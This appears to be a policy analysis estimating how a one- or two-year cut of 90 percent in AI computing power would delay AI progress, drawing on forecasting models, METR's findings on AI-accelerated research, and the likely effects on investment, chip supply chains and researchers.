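A developer with a tenth of its chips could still give a few important tasks 100 times the usual compute, but it couldn't do so for millions of customers. The best results from an existing model would therefore fall very little and might keep improving, while the results available to ordinary users could get much worse. An attacker or a military needs only a few excellent answers, so a cut would limit the most dangerous uses of existing models less than everyday ones.

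Cheaper models could restore much of the everyday use lost to the cut. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the model nearly matches Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price per token. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that it equalled Astra on DeepSWE, a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. On a test of computer use, it came within 2.1 points of Astra at about a seventh of the cost per task. On a test of scientific work, Astra still scored higher, but it cost $23.80 per task compared with $5.47 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

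If these savings reflect compute, the 4 units that a developer might have left for customers could do as much work as 20 units running Astra, which is half of the old service. The compute saving could be smaller, because prices also reflect profit margins. OpenAI also had all its chips running when it developed the model.

Distillation is a standard way to make a model that takes less compute to run, but it cannot improve the best model and would use compute that could have gone toward doing so. Developers with many customers would probably distill anyway, because they could return the chips it freed from serving to research.

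### How much of a normal year could this replace?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but estimates of software progress allow a rough calculation. Pretraining software improved about threefold a year, while estimates that include post-training are around sixfold to tenfold. If the whole difference came from improving models after pretraining, that work would account for a factor of 2 to 3.3 a year, or about two and a half to almost four months of a normal year's progress.

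The subtraction is crude because the estimates use different methods and cover different years. The cut would also reduce the contribution from reinforcement learning to perhaps a fifth of normal, while tools and memory would improve at closer to the normal rate. One to three months of progress in the first year seems a fair guess. The earlier estimates already include this gain as software progress, so it should not be added to them. It does make their worst case less severe, because that case assumed the best existing model would not improve at all, so a one-year cut would cause a full twelve-month delay.

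The largest risk to this guess is another discovery like reasoning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have fitted easily into a tenth of a frontier developer's compute, and a new technique with a tenfold gain on most tasks would by itself make up about eight months of the delay. Finding one would take many experiments beyond the final run, but developers could still do it.

Gains would probably be smaller in the second year. Davidson and colleagues thought some techniques, such as submitting a model's most common answer from many attempts, could give only a one-time gain. They also found that larger models often benefit more from these techniques, and that some work only on models that are big enough. Developers that cannot train larger models would therefore lose one of their usual sources of improvement.

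## What do models of AI progress predict, and does the timing of the cut matter?

The most detailed model of a tenfold cut in research compute predicts that AI progress would be about six times slower. A cut of only a year or two would slow progress by an even larger factor, because the effect is strongest at the start. A year of the cut would probably yield one to three months of normal progress. The starting date hardly changes the length of the delay, but it strongly affects which AI systems are delayed.

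Models of AI progress are useful because the effects of a cut interact. Developers with fewer chips find fewer good algorithms and have less training compute to use the ones they find. Separate estimates for training and research can't show the combined effect.

### How the model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, predicts when AI will reach milestones such as Automated Coder (the full automation of coding at an AI company) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). In July 2026, the LessWrong post on takeoff with 10× less compute adapted this model to a company that keeps a tenth of its research compute.

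In the adapted version, each operation counts at the software efficiency the developer had when it spent it, not at today's. Effective compute E then grows at this rate:

growth rate of E = T × S ÷ E

T is the training compute a developer uses per year, S is its software efficiency, and E is the effective compute it has accumulated. If T normally grows fivefold a year and S tenfold, E grows fiftyfold a year, so about 98 percent of E is less than a year old. A tenfold cut in T immediately slows the growth of E tenfold, even though the developer keeps all its existing models.

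Software efficiency improves according to a simplified form of the production function that Whitfill and Wu use:

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^b

R is research effort, which varies with experiment compute raised to the power e (the elasticity), and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

### Where the sixfold figure comes from

After the first day, software keeps improving, so each remaining operation accomplishes more and the growth of E recovers somewhat, until E grows as fast as S.

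We can find the slowdown at that point by comparing two developers with equally capable models and fixed compute, one of which has a tenth of the other's chips. If the slowdown factor is N, the smaller developer's growth rate, T × S ÷ E, is 1/N of the larger one's. Its T is a tenth of the larger developer's and its E is the same, so its S must be 10/N times as high. Its software is better because it took longer to reach the same capability and found more algorithms on the way.

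Better software also makes the next improvement harder to find. The smaller developer has 10^e times less research effort, and its ideas are (10/N)^b times harder to find, so its software improves more slowly by both factors combined:

N = 10^e × (10/N)^b

Solving for N gives

N = 10^((e + b) ÷ (1 + b))

If ideas never got harder to find, b would be 0 and N would be 10^e, the factor by which research effort falls. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, N would approach the full 10. With e at 0.6 and b at 0.8, N is 6.

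| Elasticity of research to compute (e) | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.45 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.75 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |

The post ran simulations with the AI Futures Project's ranges for each parameter and got a median N of about 6, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. The next largest source is the elasticity, which the project estimated by polling AI researchers. At the median parameters, N stayed between 5.2 and 6 regardless of the capability level when the cut began. In a run where the cut came two years before Automated Coder, the median N fell to about 5.

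Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which labour accounts for two thirds of research effort. That estimate gives a similar answer. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, it implies that b is about 1.05 and N is 4.7.

The same formula works for cuts of other sizes. With e at 0.6 and b at 0.8, a developer that stopped serving customers, so that its research compute fell only sixfold, would progress about four times slower. One that had to use most of its remaining chips to serve customers, so that its research compute fell twentyfold, would progress about ten times slower. A hundredfold fall would slow progress by a factor of 36.

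### What could make the slowdown larger or smaller

The sixfold figure is the slowdown for a developer that loses 90 percent of its chips, relative to one whose chips and staff stay constant. Real developers add chips every year, so the slowdown relative to their progress without the cut is larger than sixfold.

The model also treats AI progress as a single training run that never stops, although developers sometimes have to start from scratch. The post concludes that a real cut would, if anything, slow progress more than the model predicts.

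In the model's equations, a software improvement makes AI systems more capable only after a developer has trained with it. Scaffolding can improve a system without new training, so the model probably understates what developers could do during a cut.

The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays constant over a tenfold range, which nobody has tested. The post defends this assumption for takeoff, when almost all research effort in the AI Futures Model depends on experiment compute, but says it might not hold today.

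### A cut that ends after one or two years

The post gives no figure for a temporary cut, but its equations allow a rough calculation. Suppose again that before the cut, training compute was growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds, and software efficiency tenfold. On the day of the cut, training compute falls to a tenth of its previous level and stays there, while software efficiency begins growing at a quarter of its old pace, or about 1.8-fold a year.

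In the first year of the cut, effective compute would grow by 53 percent, which normally takes 1.3 months. Over two years it would grow about 2.5-fold, which normally takes 2.8 months. If progress returned to its old speed when the cut ended, a one-year cut would delay progress by 10.7 months and a two-year cut by 21.2 months.

These delays are larger than a steady sixfold slowdown would produce, partly because normal progress includes the growth in chips and partly because the rate of progress takes time to recover. Progress would be ten times slower than normal on the first day, 8.6 times slower after a year and 7.8 times slower after two. It would eventually settle at 6.8 times slower, but the cut would end long before that.

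The pace of software during the cut is the least certain input, yet over one year it hardly affects the result.

| Software progress during the cut | Normal progress made in one year | Delay from a one-year cut | Normal progress made in two years | Delay from a two-year cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 1.0 months | 11.0 months | 1.8 months | 22.2 months |
| A quarter of the old pace | 1.3 months | 10.7 months | 2.8 months | 21.2 months |
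| Half the old pace | 1.7 months | 10.3 months | 4.3 months | 19.7 months |
| The full old pace | 2.8 months | 9.2 months | 8.8 months | 15.2 months |

Even if researchers kept finding new algorithms as fast as before the cut, they would have too little compute to train models with them. The pace of software progress matters much more in the second year than in the first, because the improvements have had time to compound.

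The result also depends little on the normal rate of software progress. If software normally improves sixfold a year instead of tenfold, a year at a quarter of that pace still yields about 1.3 months of normal progress, and two years yield 2.6. The size of the fall in research compute matters more. If research compute falls sixfold and software improves at a third of its normal pace, one year yields 2.1 months of progress and two years yield 4.3. If it falls twentyfold and software improves at a sixth of its normal pace, one year yields 0.7 months and two years yield 1.4.

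Scaffolding would add to this progress, perhaps bringing the first year's total to two or three months' worth and reducing the delay from a one-year cut to nine or ten months. That delay is still almost twice the five-month minimum that the lag of Chinese developers suggests.

### What happens if chips only stop growing

Most published forecasts that assume less compute cover a milder case, in which developers keep their chips but add new ones more slowly. Investors may slow that growth anyway. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will prefer to fund growth in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the returns before funding the next step. Larger projects also take longer to plan and build.

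Whitfill and colleagues study how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective training compute, and that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at constant rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, so under these assumptions the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute. Halving compute growth would then halve the growth of time horizons. If human researchers are included as a second input, it would slow that growth by about 45 percent instead.

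This holds only if each doubling of training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The team tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, because each family includes several sizes that the developer trained in the same way. A single slope for both families explained 90.6 percent of the variation in time horizon within each family and benchmark. Meta had trained its larger models on the same amount of text as its smaller ones, which wastes compute. Correcting for this kind of waste raised the figure to 94.9 percent.

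The slope implies that a model trained with a tenth of the compute and the same software has a time horizon about 2.8 times shorter. The conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted to other data gives a factor of about four, which roughly agrees.

The evidence is thin, as the team admits. It covers only two model families, and the team estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains from extra compute also seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. If they do shrink, slower compute growth would delay milestones more. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the delay to a one-week time horizon was seven years instead of two.

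The main forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks 50 percent of the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because developers reach the easier ones before compute growth slows.

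This model suits a gradual slowdown much better than a sudden cut. If compute stopped growing, the formula predicts that AI progress would stop too, but researchers with a fixed number of chips would keep finding improvements for years, at a slowing rate. The team leaves out this gradual adjustment because it takes only months when compute is growing quickly, but a one- or two-year cut would end before the adjustment did. Taken literally, the formula also predicts that time horizons would shrink when chips disappear, although developers would still have their best models.

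### Freezing the chips in 2027 or in 2029

The AI Futures Model does include the adjustment. In one set of runs, training compute and experiment compute both stopped growing permanently on a chosen date. The runs used the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose estimates at the time put Automated Coder in 2030.

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | From Automated Coder to ASI |
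|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| At the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| At the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Freezing the chips three years before the milestone delays it by nine years, and freezing them a little over a year before delays it by about one year. A freeze has no immediate effect because developers keep the chips they already have. They lose the growth they would have had, and that loss builds up slowly.

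Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year and the number of human researchers about twofold. Researchers' answers suggest that compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort. When compute stops growing, software progress gradually falls towards 30 percent of its normal speed, averaging about half over the first twelve years. Because training compute has also stopped growing, the developer loses all of its hardware progress as well as roughly half of its software progress, and advances at about a quarter of normal speed. Over twelve years, this produces the nine-year delay.

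A 90 percent cut works much faster than freezing the chips. Under the same assumptions as the temporary-cut calculation, with software improving at full speed, a one-year freeze would cause a delay of about three and a half months, a third of the delay from the cut. Buterin wants a switch to use once danger is already visible. A freeze would do little that late, so he would need the cut.

Even a permanent cut causes less delay if it comes late. A commenter on the July post used its software model to study military strikes that destroyed 90 percent of the leading developer's compute and damaged the chip supply chain. In the model, early strikes delayed ASI by about seven and a half years, but strikes just before ASI would have finished training delayed it by only about six months. The figures are one person's modelling, but the pattern is to be expected because a developer that is almost finished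 has little training left to slow down.

### How much AI already contributes to AI research

The effect of a cut also depends on how much of the research AI does. If b is 0.8, N is 4.8 with the AI 2027 survey's elasticity for human researchers (0.43) and 7.1 with its elasticity for AI agents (0.73).

The best recent evidence on AI's share comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's main finding that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

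Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's estimate that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from the use of AI, though METR calls the estimate very uncertain. If both figures are right, AI accounts for nearly two fifths of Anthropic's current speed. Anthropic's researchers still use it mostly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

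METR's figure is higher than most earlier ones. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times in its document on Opus 5.5. Anthropic's estimate in its document on Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR got a higher number because it included unreleased Anthropic models.

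This finding calls for caution, partly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if staff do write code 12 times faster, they may wait just as long for experiments to finish.

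The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks mislead because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI doing much shorter tasks in real work. He reports that, at an 80 percent success rate, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict. He has little comparable data for Anthropic, which has not published the same detail, so his evidence doesn't directly contradict METR's finding. A company's models could improve twice as fast on benchmarks while their usefulness for messy research grew slowly.

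Naam's earlier essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If AI can't keep improving itself because ideas run out quickly, b is high in the formula for N, and a cut in compute slows progress by closer to the full factor of ten. People who doubt an intelligence explosion for this reason have less reason to want a cut, but they should expect it to slow progress more than believers do.

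### Why the delay in months changes so little

Even if AI took over all research and raised the slowdown factor from 4.8 to 7.1, the delay from a one-year cut would grow only from 9.5 months to 10.3. A faster starting speed also makes little difference. If better software had already doubled a developer's rate of progress, the temporary-cut calculation gives 1.6 months of progress at the new normal pace in the first year, instead of 1.3.

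But AI now advances more in a month than it used to. If METR is right about Anthropic, a ten-month delay starting now would hold back about as much progress as a twenty-month delay starting in early 2025, and later delays would hold back even more if AI speeds up research further. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

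Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will reach the important milestones. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's staff had median dates for Automated Coder that ranged from 2027 to 2030. By November, the project's median date for AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was July 2027, ronbodkin (2026) reports in *AI Takeoff*. In his variant of the project's model, AI quickly gets better at predicting which small experiments will work at large scale, because it can check the answer, but it gets better much more slowly at judging whether a good test score reflects real value. This variant reaches the same milestone in February 2029, or in June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate.

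A one-year cut beginning in January 2027 would delay either forecast date by roughly 10 or 11 months, to late spring 2028 or around the end of 2029, if progress would otherwise have been steady and returned to its old speed afterwards. During the cut, AI would be about five months of normal progress away from matching top experts on the earlier forecast, and about two years away on the later one.

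### Why a permanent percentage limit buys time early

Unlike a temporary cut, a lasting limit, such as a rule that caps capabilities research at a fixed share of compute, multiplies the time needed for each stage by about the same number. But as AI speeds up research, later stages take less time to begin with, so the limit adds less delay to them.

If three successive stages of takeoff would normally take 12, 6 and 3 months, a sixfold slowdown would add 60 months to the first, 30 to the second and 15 to the third. Most of the extra time would come while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have most of it later, because it thinks the last stages are the most dangerous and that more capable AI could help more with safety research.

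The project modelled its compute floors as if companies adopted them when they reached Automated Coder. For a company that had used 60 percent of its compute to make models more capable, the floors would cut research compute to a sixth and so slow progress about fourfold.

Under the formula, the milder 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose would slow progress about threefold. Their estimate of a one-year delay is consistent with this if the intelligence explosion would otherwise come about six months after the cap began in January 2027. If it would otherwise come two years after the cap began, a threefold slowdown that stayed in place would delay it by four years. So people who expect a later intelligence explosion should expect the same cap to delay it by much longer.

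Some proposals try to shift the extra time to later stages, when AI is more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. While progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one, so the rule would barely slow research. During a fast takeoff, a model that old would be far behind, and research would slow a lot. The project expects this rule to allow faster progress than the floors at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. A blog post by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, argues that pauses do not maximise the time spent in the critical range of capabilities. It favours limits on research compute that change as AI improves, along with a tax on deploying more capable systems.

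### Choosing the moment for a temporary cut

Buterin's cut would hold developers in a narrow range of capability for a year or two, so it avoids this problem with percentages. Whoever controls the switch would choose the range. If they used it when AI reaches Automated Coder, the world would have a year or two with AI that could already write all of an AI company's software, whereas using it today would give the same amount of time with weaker systems.

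That is an argument for waiting, but the AI Futures Project gives reasons not to wait too long. A government might change its mind before the time came. People might not agree that AI had reached the Automated Coder milestone until it had passed more dangerous ones. An early, milder restriction would teach officials how to run a stricter one. The project's staff agree that aggressive restrictions should start at about Automated Coder, but disagree on whether starting them now would be clearly good or roughly neutral.

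The hardest part may be recognizing when to make the cut. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from internal models it has not released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. A government that watched only public models would see the warning signs months late. Cutting computing power then would still delay the next generation of models, but developers would already have the ones that caused the alarm.

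## What would happen to investment, chip production and researchers?

The delays calculated so far assume that progress returns to its old speed as soon as the cut ends. This requires that investors still want to pay for chips, factories can still make them, and researchers have not left the field. A one-year cut with a firm end date would probably preserve most of these conditions. A cut with no clear end could delay chip production for longer than the cut itself lasts, because factories and data centres take years to build and few people would start new ones.

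### Who would lose money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, mostly on chips and data centres. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (the cash left after capital spending) was minus $45.2 billion for the quarter, down from plus $36.4 billion a year earlier.

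A cut could at first improve these companies' cash position by reducing their capital spending. Before capital spending, the three generated roughly $117 billion in the quarter. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $82 billion from advertising and $31 billion from its cloud business. If Alphabet had lost all its cloud revenue, saved nothing on costs and stopped capital spending, it would still have ended the quarter with more cash than it actually did. Its advertising systems also use AI chips, so some advertising revenue would be at risk too.

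But Alphabet couldn't simply stop buying. *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, puts the company's purchase commitments at $924 billion, with another $152 billion in leases that have not started and other obligations. How much Alphabet could cancel depends on the contracts.

AI developers would lose a much larger share of their revenue. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). But the company is now better protected than its September accounts suggest. It listed its shares on 19 November and is expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared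 gains since* (2026) also reports a private placement of $26 billion with companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC. Adding the cash it held in September gives a total of about $237 billion.

Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for compute and other purchases in the year to September 2027. If the remaining $826 billion were spread evenly over nine years, it would owe about $92 billion in the second year. It spent about $8 billion on everything except compute in the first half of 2026. On these figures, it could probably survive even a two-year cut with almost no customers, which looked doubtful before it listed its shares. It might owe less, because some of the payments depend on how much capacity its suppliers deliver, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Developers that had not yet listed their shares would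 be worse off, because a cut would probably keep them from raising money on the stock market.

If developers spent less on computing, chip owners would lose that revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the terms of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), either side could end an earlier version with 90 days' notice. If that clause survived the later amendments, Anthropic could leave after paying about $9 billion. SpaceX, which plans to spend $278 billion on data centres in 2027, would then lose about $37 billion a year in revenue.

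Scarcity would raise prices, which would offset some of these losses, depending on how customers respond. Suppose a 1 percent price rise normally reduces the compute customers buy by 2 percent. If sellers then had only a tenth as much to sell, they could charge about three times as much, and their revenue would fall to about a third instead of a tenth. If a 1 percent price rise instead reduced purchases by 3 percent, revenue would fall to about a fifth. Governments might not allow such prices, though, especially if hospitals and public agencies were among the buyers.

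### Loans secured on chips

Much of the building relies on borrowed money. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. The companies could probably repay these bonds with income from their other businesses. Loans that depend on particular chips or buildings are riskier.

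The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, explains how these loans work in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). A separate company borrows money, builds or buys a data centre, and leases it to a cloud company. The lease payments repay the debt, most of which never appears in the cloud company's accounts. Chips can be financed the same way. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 reconstructed from the record* describes a planned debt deal of about $36 billion in which such a company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would guarantee part of their resale value to the safest class of lenders.

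During a cut, a lender could take back the chips but would struggle to sell them because buyers couldn't use them. Even in an ordinary slump, AI hardware is poor collateral. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models AI companies as competitors for a few dominant positions. In the model, the hardware has few other uses, so forced sales in a bust cause losses that grow with the amount of debt, and one company's failure can spread to others.

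Construction contractors may be the most financially vulnerable part of the supply chain. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) warns that the firms that design and build data centres have comparatively weak balance sheets, and that many borrowers in the supply chain could struggle to repay their debts if the cloud companies halted their spending. The industry would need the same contractors after the cut. In January, the BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had called the risks to financial stability moderate. Neither publication considered a government order to switch off the chips.

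Losses would also reach stock market investors, not only those who lend to data centres. AI stocks make up about 44 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*. A government that ordered a cut would therefore face strong pressure to end it early.

### A known end date or an open one

Suppose a chip would earn the same amount in each of five years, just enough in total to cover its price. If a cut removes 90 percent of a year's income, the owner loses 18 percent of the total after one year and 36 percent after two. A lender who had financed 70 percent of the price could still be repaid in full after a one-year cut, but not after a two-year one. This calculation leaves out interest and any rise in prices, but it shows why a second year would cause many more defaults than the first.

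An open-ended cut would be worse for lenders than a fixed cut of the same average length. Suppose a cut lasts at least a year and, at the end of each year, has an even chance of continuing for another. It would last two years on average, but it would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting four or more, by which time most of today's chips would be close to worthless. Lenders have to prepare for that outcome, so they would refuse loans that they might make during a fixed two-year cut.

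The financial damage would also depend on when the cut happened. Oracle expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and then fall, after which it plans to pay for growth from its own income. A cut in 2027 would hit Oracle while it still depended on outside money.

### From lithography machines to data centres

An AI chip depends on a long chain of suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chip factories, or fabs, use those machines to make processors, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones. Companies such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors. Packaging plants join the processors and memory, and the finished chips go into servers in data centres, which need their own power supply.

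Epoch AI has estimated how long most of these projects take. The table uses those estimates to show the latest date a company could start and still be ready when the cut ends.

| Project | Usual lead time | Latest start, one-year cut | Latest start, two-year cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying finished chips | 6 months | 6 months into the cut | 18 months into the cut |
| Getting lithography machines from ASML | 12 to 18 months | 0 to 6 months before the cut | 6 to 12 months into the cut |
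| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years | 0 to 12 months before the cut | 0 to 12 months into the cut |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | 2 years | 1 year before the cut | first day of the cut |
| Building a new advanced fab | 4 to 5 years | 3 to 4 years before the cut | 2 to 3 years before the cut |

During a one-year cut with a firm end date, a company has good reason to finish almost everything it has begun, because any project it stops will be late when chips can run again. If nobody knows the end date, companies will prefer to wait, and most of these lead times will start only once the cut is over. A fab upgrade that a company had postponed would then arrive two years after the cut ended.

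Some of these lead times could be shorter in an emergency. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one to two years is more typical. Production of lithography machines is much harder to speed up, since one company makes the most advanced ones.

Companies would probably cancel orders for finished AI chips first, then data centres they had not started building. Packaging lines that serve mostly AI chips would have little other work. Fabs and memory plants could switch products more easily, because the same equipment can make processors and memory for phones, cars and ordinary computers. These plants also cost a lot to build but relatively little to run, so their owners usually keep them running even when prices are low. In the memory slump of 2023, SK Hynix cut its investment by about half but kept developing high-bandwidth memory.

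Restarting a fab after a short stop takes weeks or months. A winter storm in Texas forced Samsung to shut its Austin fab in February 2021, and the plant needed about six weeks to return to normal output, even though its staff were still there and the machines had been idle only briefly. After a year's closure, the owner would also have to rehire and retrain people, test every machine again and bring the share of working chips back up.

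### Would hardware fall behind by more than the length of the cut?

One side of this argument holds that chipmakers expand only when they expect large orders. Their most important customers are now AI developers and cloud companies, whose spending pays for new fabs and chip designs. Even during the AI boom, manufacturers expanded too cautiously to prevent a chip shortage, so they would be unlikely to expand for customers who were barred from using the chips they bought.

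The other side replies that the shortage came from the time it takes to build fabs and from Nvidia's power to keep prices high, not from caution. Chips have many uses besides training the largest models, so if developers stopped training, customers would still want more inference every year and chipmakers would keep supplying it.

This reply works much better against a training ban than against a 90 percent cut, which also removes most of the compute for inference. Demand would remain, and investors would clearly see it in the very high prices for the remaining compute. But chipmakers could sell only to buyers willing to hold chips until the cut ended, and few would be willing without a firm end date.

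Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, which makes it possible to roughly quantify the disagreement.

| Chip output during a one-year cut | How far output is behind its old path afterwards |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold | 0 months |
| Grows at half that pace | 6 months |
| Stays flat | 12 months |
| Halves | 21 months |

So hardware would fall behind by more than the length of the cut only if output shrank. Even then, the last row is probably too pessimistic, because idle plants could return to their old output faster than companies could build new ones.

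The semiconductor industry has recovered from slumps at very different speeds. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dotcom bubble burst, and did not pass their 2000 level until 2004. They fell by about 9 percent in 2009 and rose by almost a third the next year. The recovery after 2001 was slower mainly because customers had overbought before the slump, whereas in 2009 they had mostly postponed their purchases. Recovery from a cut with a firm end date would be more like the one after 2009, since the need for compute would remain.

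Investment in technology more broadly has usually fallen less. US technology investment dropped 18.6 percent over two years after 2000, and 5 percent after the booms that ended in 1962 and 1969, according to Gulf Times' *What if the AI boom goes into reverse*. No government had switched off customers' machines in these cases, so AI investment would almost certainly fall more.

If the cut had a credible end date, chip output would probably stay flat or grow slowly for a year, leaving hardware six to twelve months behind, which is no more than the length of the cut. An open-ended cut, or one that lenders did not believe would end on time, could set hardware back two years or more. Chips left idle during the cut would still be available afterwards, which would reduce the delay to AI progress.

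### What researchers would do

The largest developers could afford to keep their staff. Anthropic's cash would cover its current non-compute spending for well over a decade. Smaller companies, which depend on their next funding round, would have to lay people off much sooner. But rich companies also cut staff to save money. Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees this autumn, even though it was the only one of the four big cloud companies with positive free cash flow.

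Shares might matter more to researchers than salaries. The Tech Portal reports that most of Anthropic's existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, although employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. If a cut came before mid-May 2027, shares that many employees could not yet sell would collapse in value. Some employees would stay in the hope of a recovery, while others would see less reason to stay.

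Earlier funding slumps suggest that researchers tend to move to where there is funding, but that a field can survive on very little. After a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government cut most of its support for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, struggled to find funding in Britain and moved to the United States. In the late 1980s, the market for expert systems, the main commercial AI of the time, collapsed, but neural network research continued at universities on modest computers. Under a global cut, researchers could not move to a country with more chips, so those who left their jobs would mostly have to work on a smaller scale or leave AI.

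In a more recent case, the chip shortage caused by US export controls did not drive researchers at Chinese companies out of the field, but they could still expect more chips every year. In the second year of a cut, engineers who keep training runs going on 100,000 chips would have little to do, and they are the people a developer would need most when the chips came back.

Losing some staff would slow research much less than losing the chips. The cut in computing power would itself slow research roughly twofold. With the labour share estimated for OpenAI, losing a fifth of the researchers as well would slow it by about another 14 percent, and losing half instead would slow it by about 37 percent. The formula treats all researchers as equally useful, so it understates the loss if the best people leave first.

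Some researchers would turn to safety work, much of which can use existing models. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would have to direct its talent towards checking that its systems are safe "even more so than it has already". That was easy to say, and a developer that expected its chips back in a year would have a strong reason to keep its best people planning the next training run. The number of researchers who moved to safety would probably depend more on their employers, and on whether governments funded or required the work, than on their own preferences. A longer cut would make the move more attractive, since there would be less to plan for.

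### Would the switch discourage investment before anyone used it?

Buterin thinks the ability to cut compute would do developers little harm until someone used it. He is right if investors think a cut is unlikely. Suppose they expect a 5 percent chance each year of a cut that lasts 18 months and removes 90 percent of the income from chips. On average they would lose a little under 7 percent of that income, roughly the same as with a 7 percent tax. At a 1 percent chance, they would lose little more than 1 percent.

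Lenders would charge more too. If a cut cost them 40 percent of what they had lent, a 5 percent chance of one each year would justify raising interest rates by about two percentage points. That would add $8 billion a year in interest on the $400 billion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to borrow in 2027. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America expects the big cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion on capital projects that year, so the extra interest would be less than 1 percent of their spending. It would hurt heavily indebted data-centre builders far more than Google or Microsoft.

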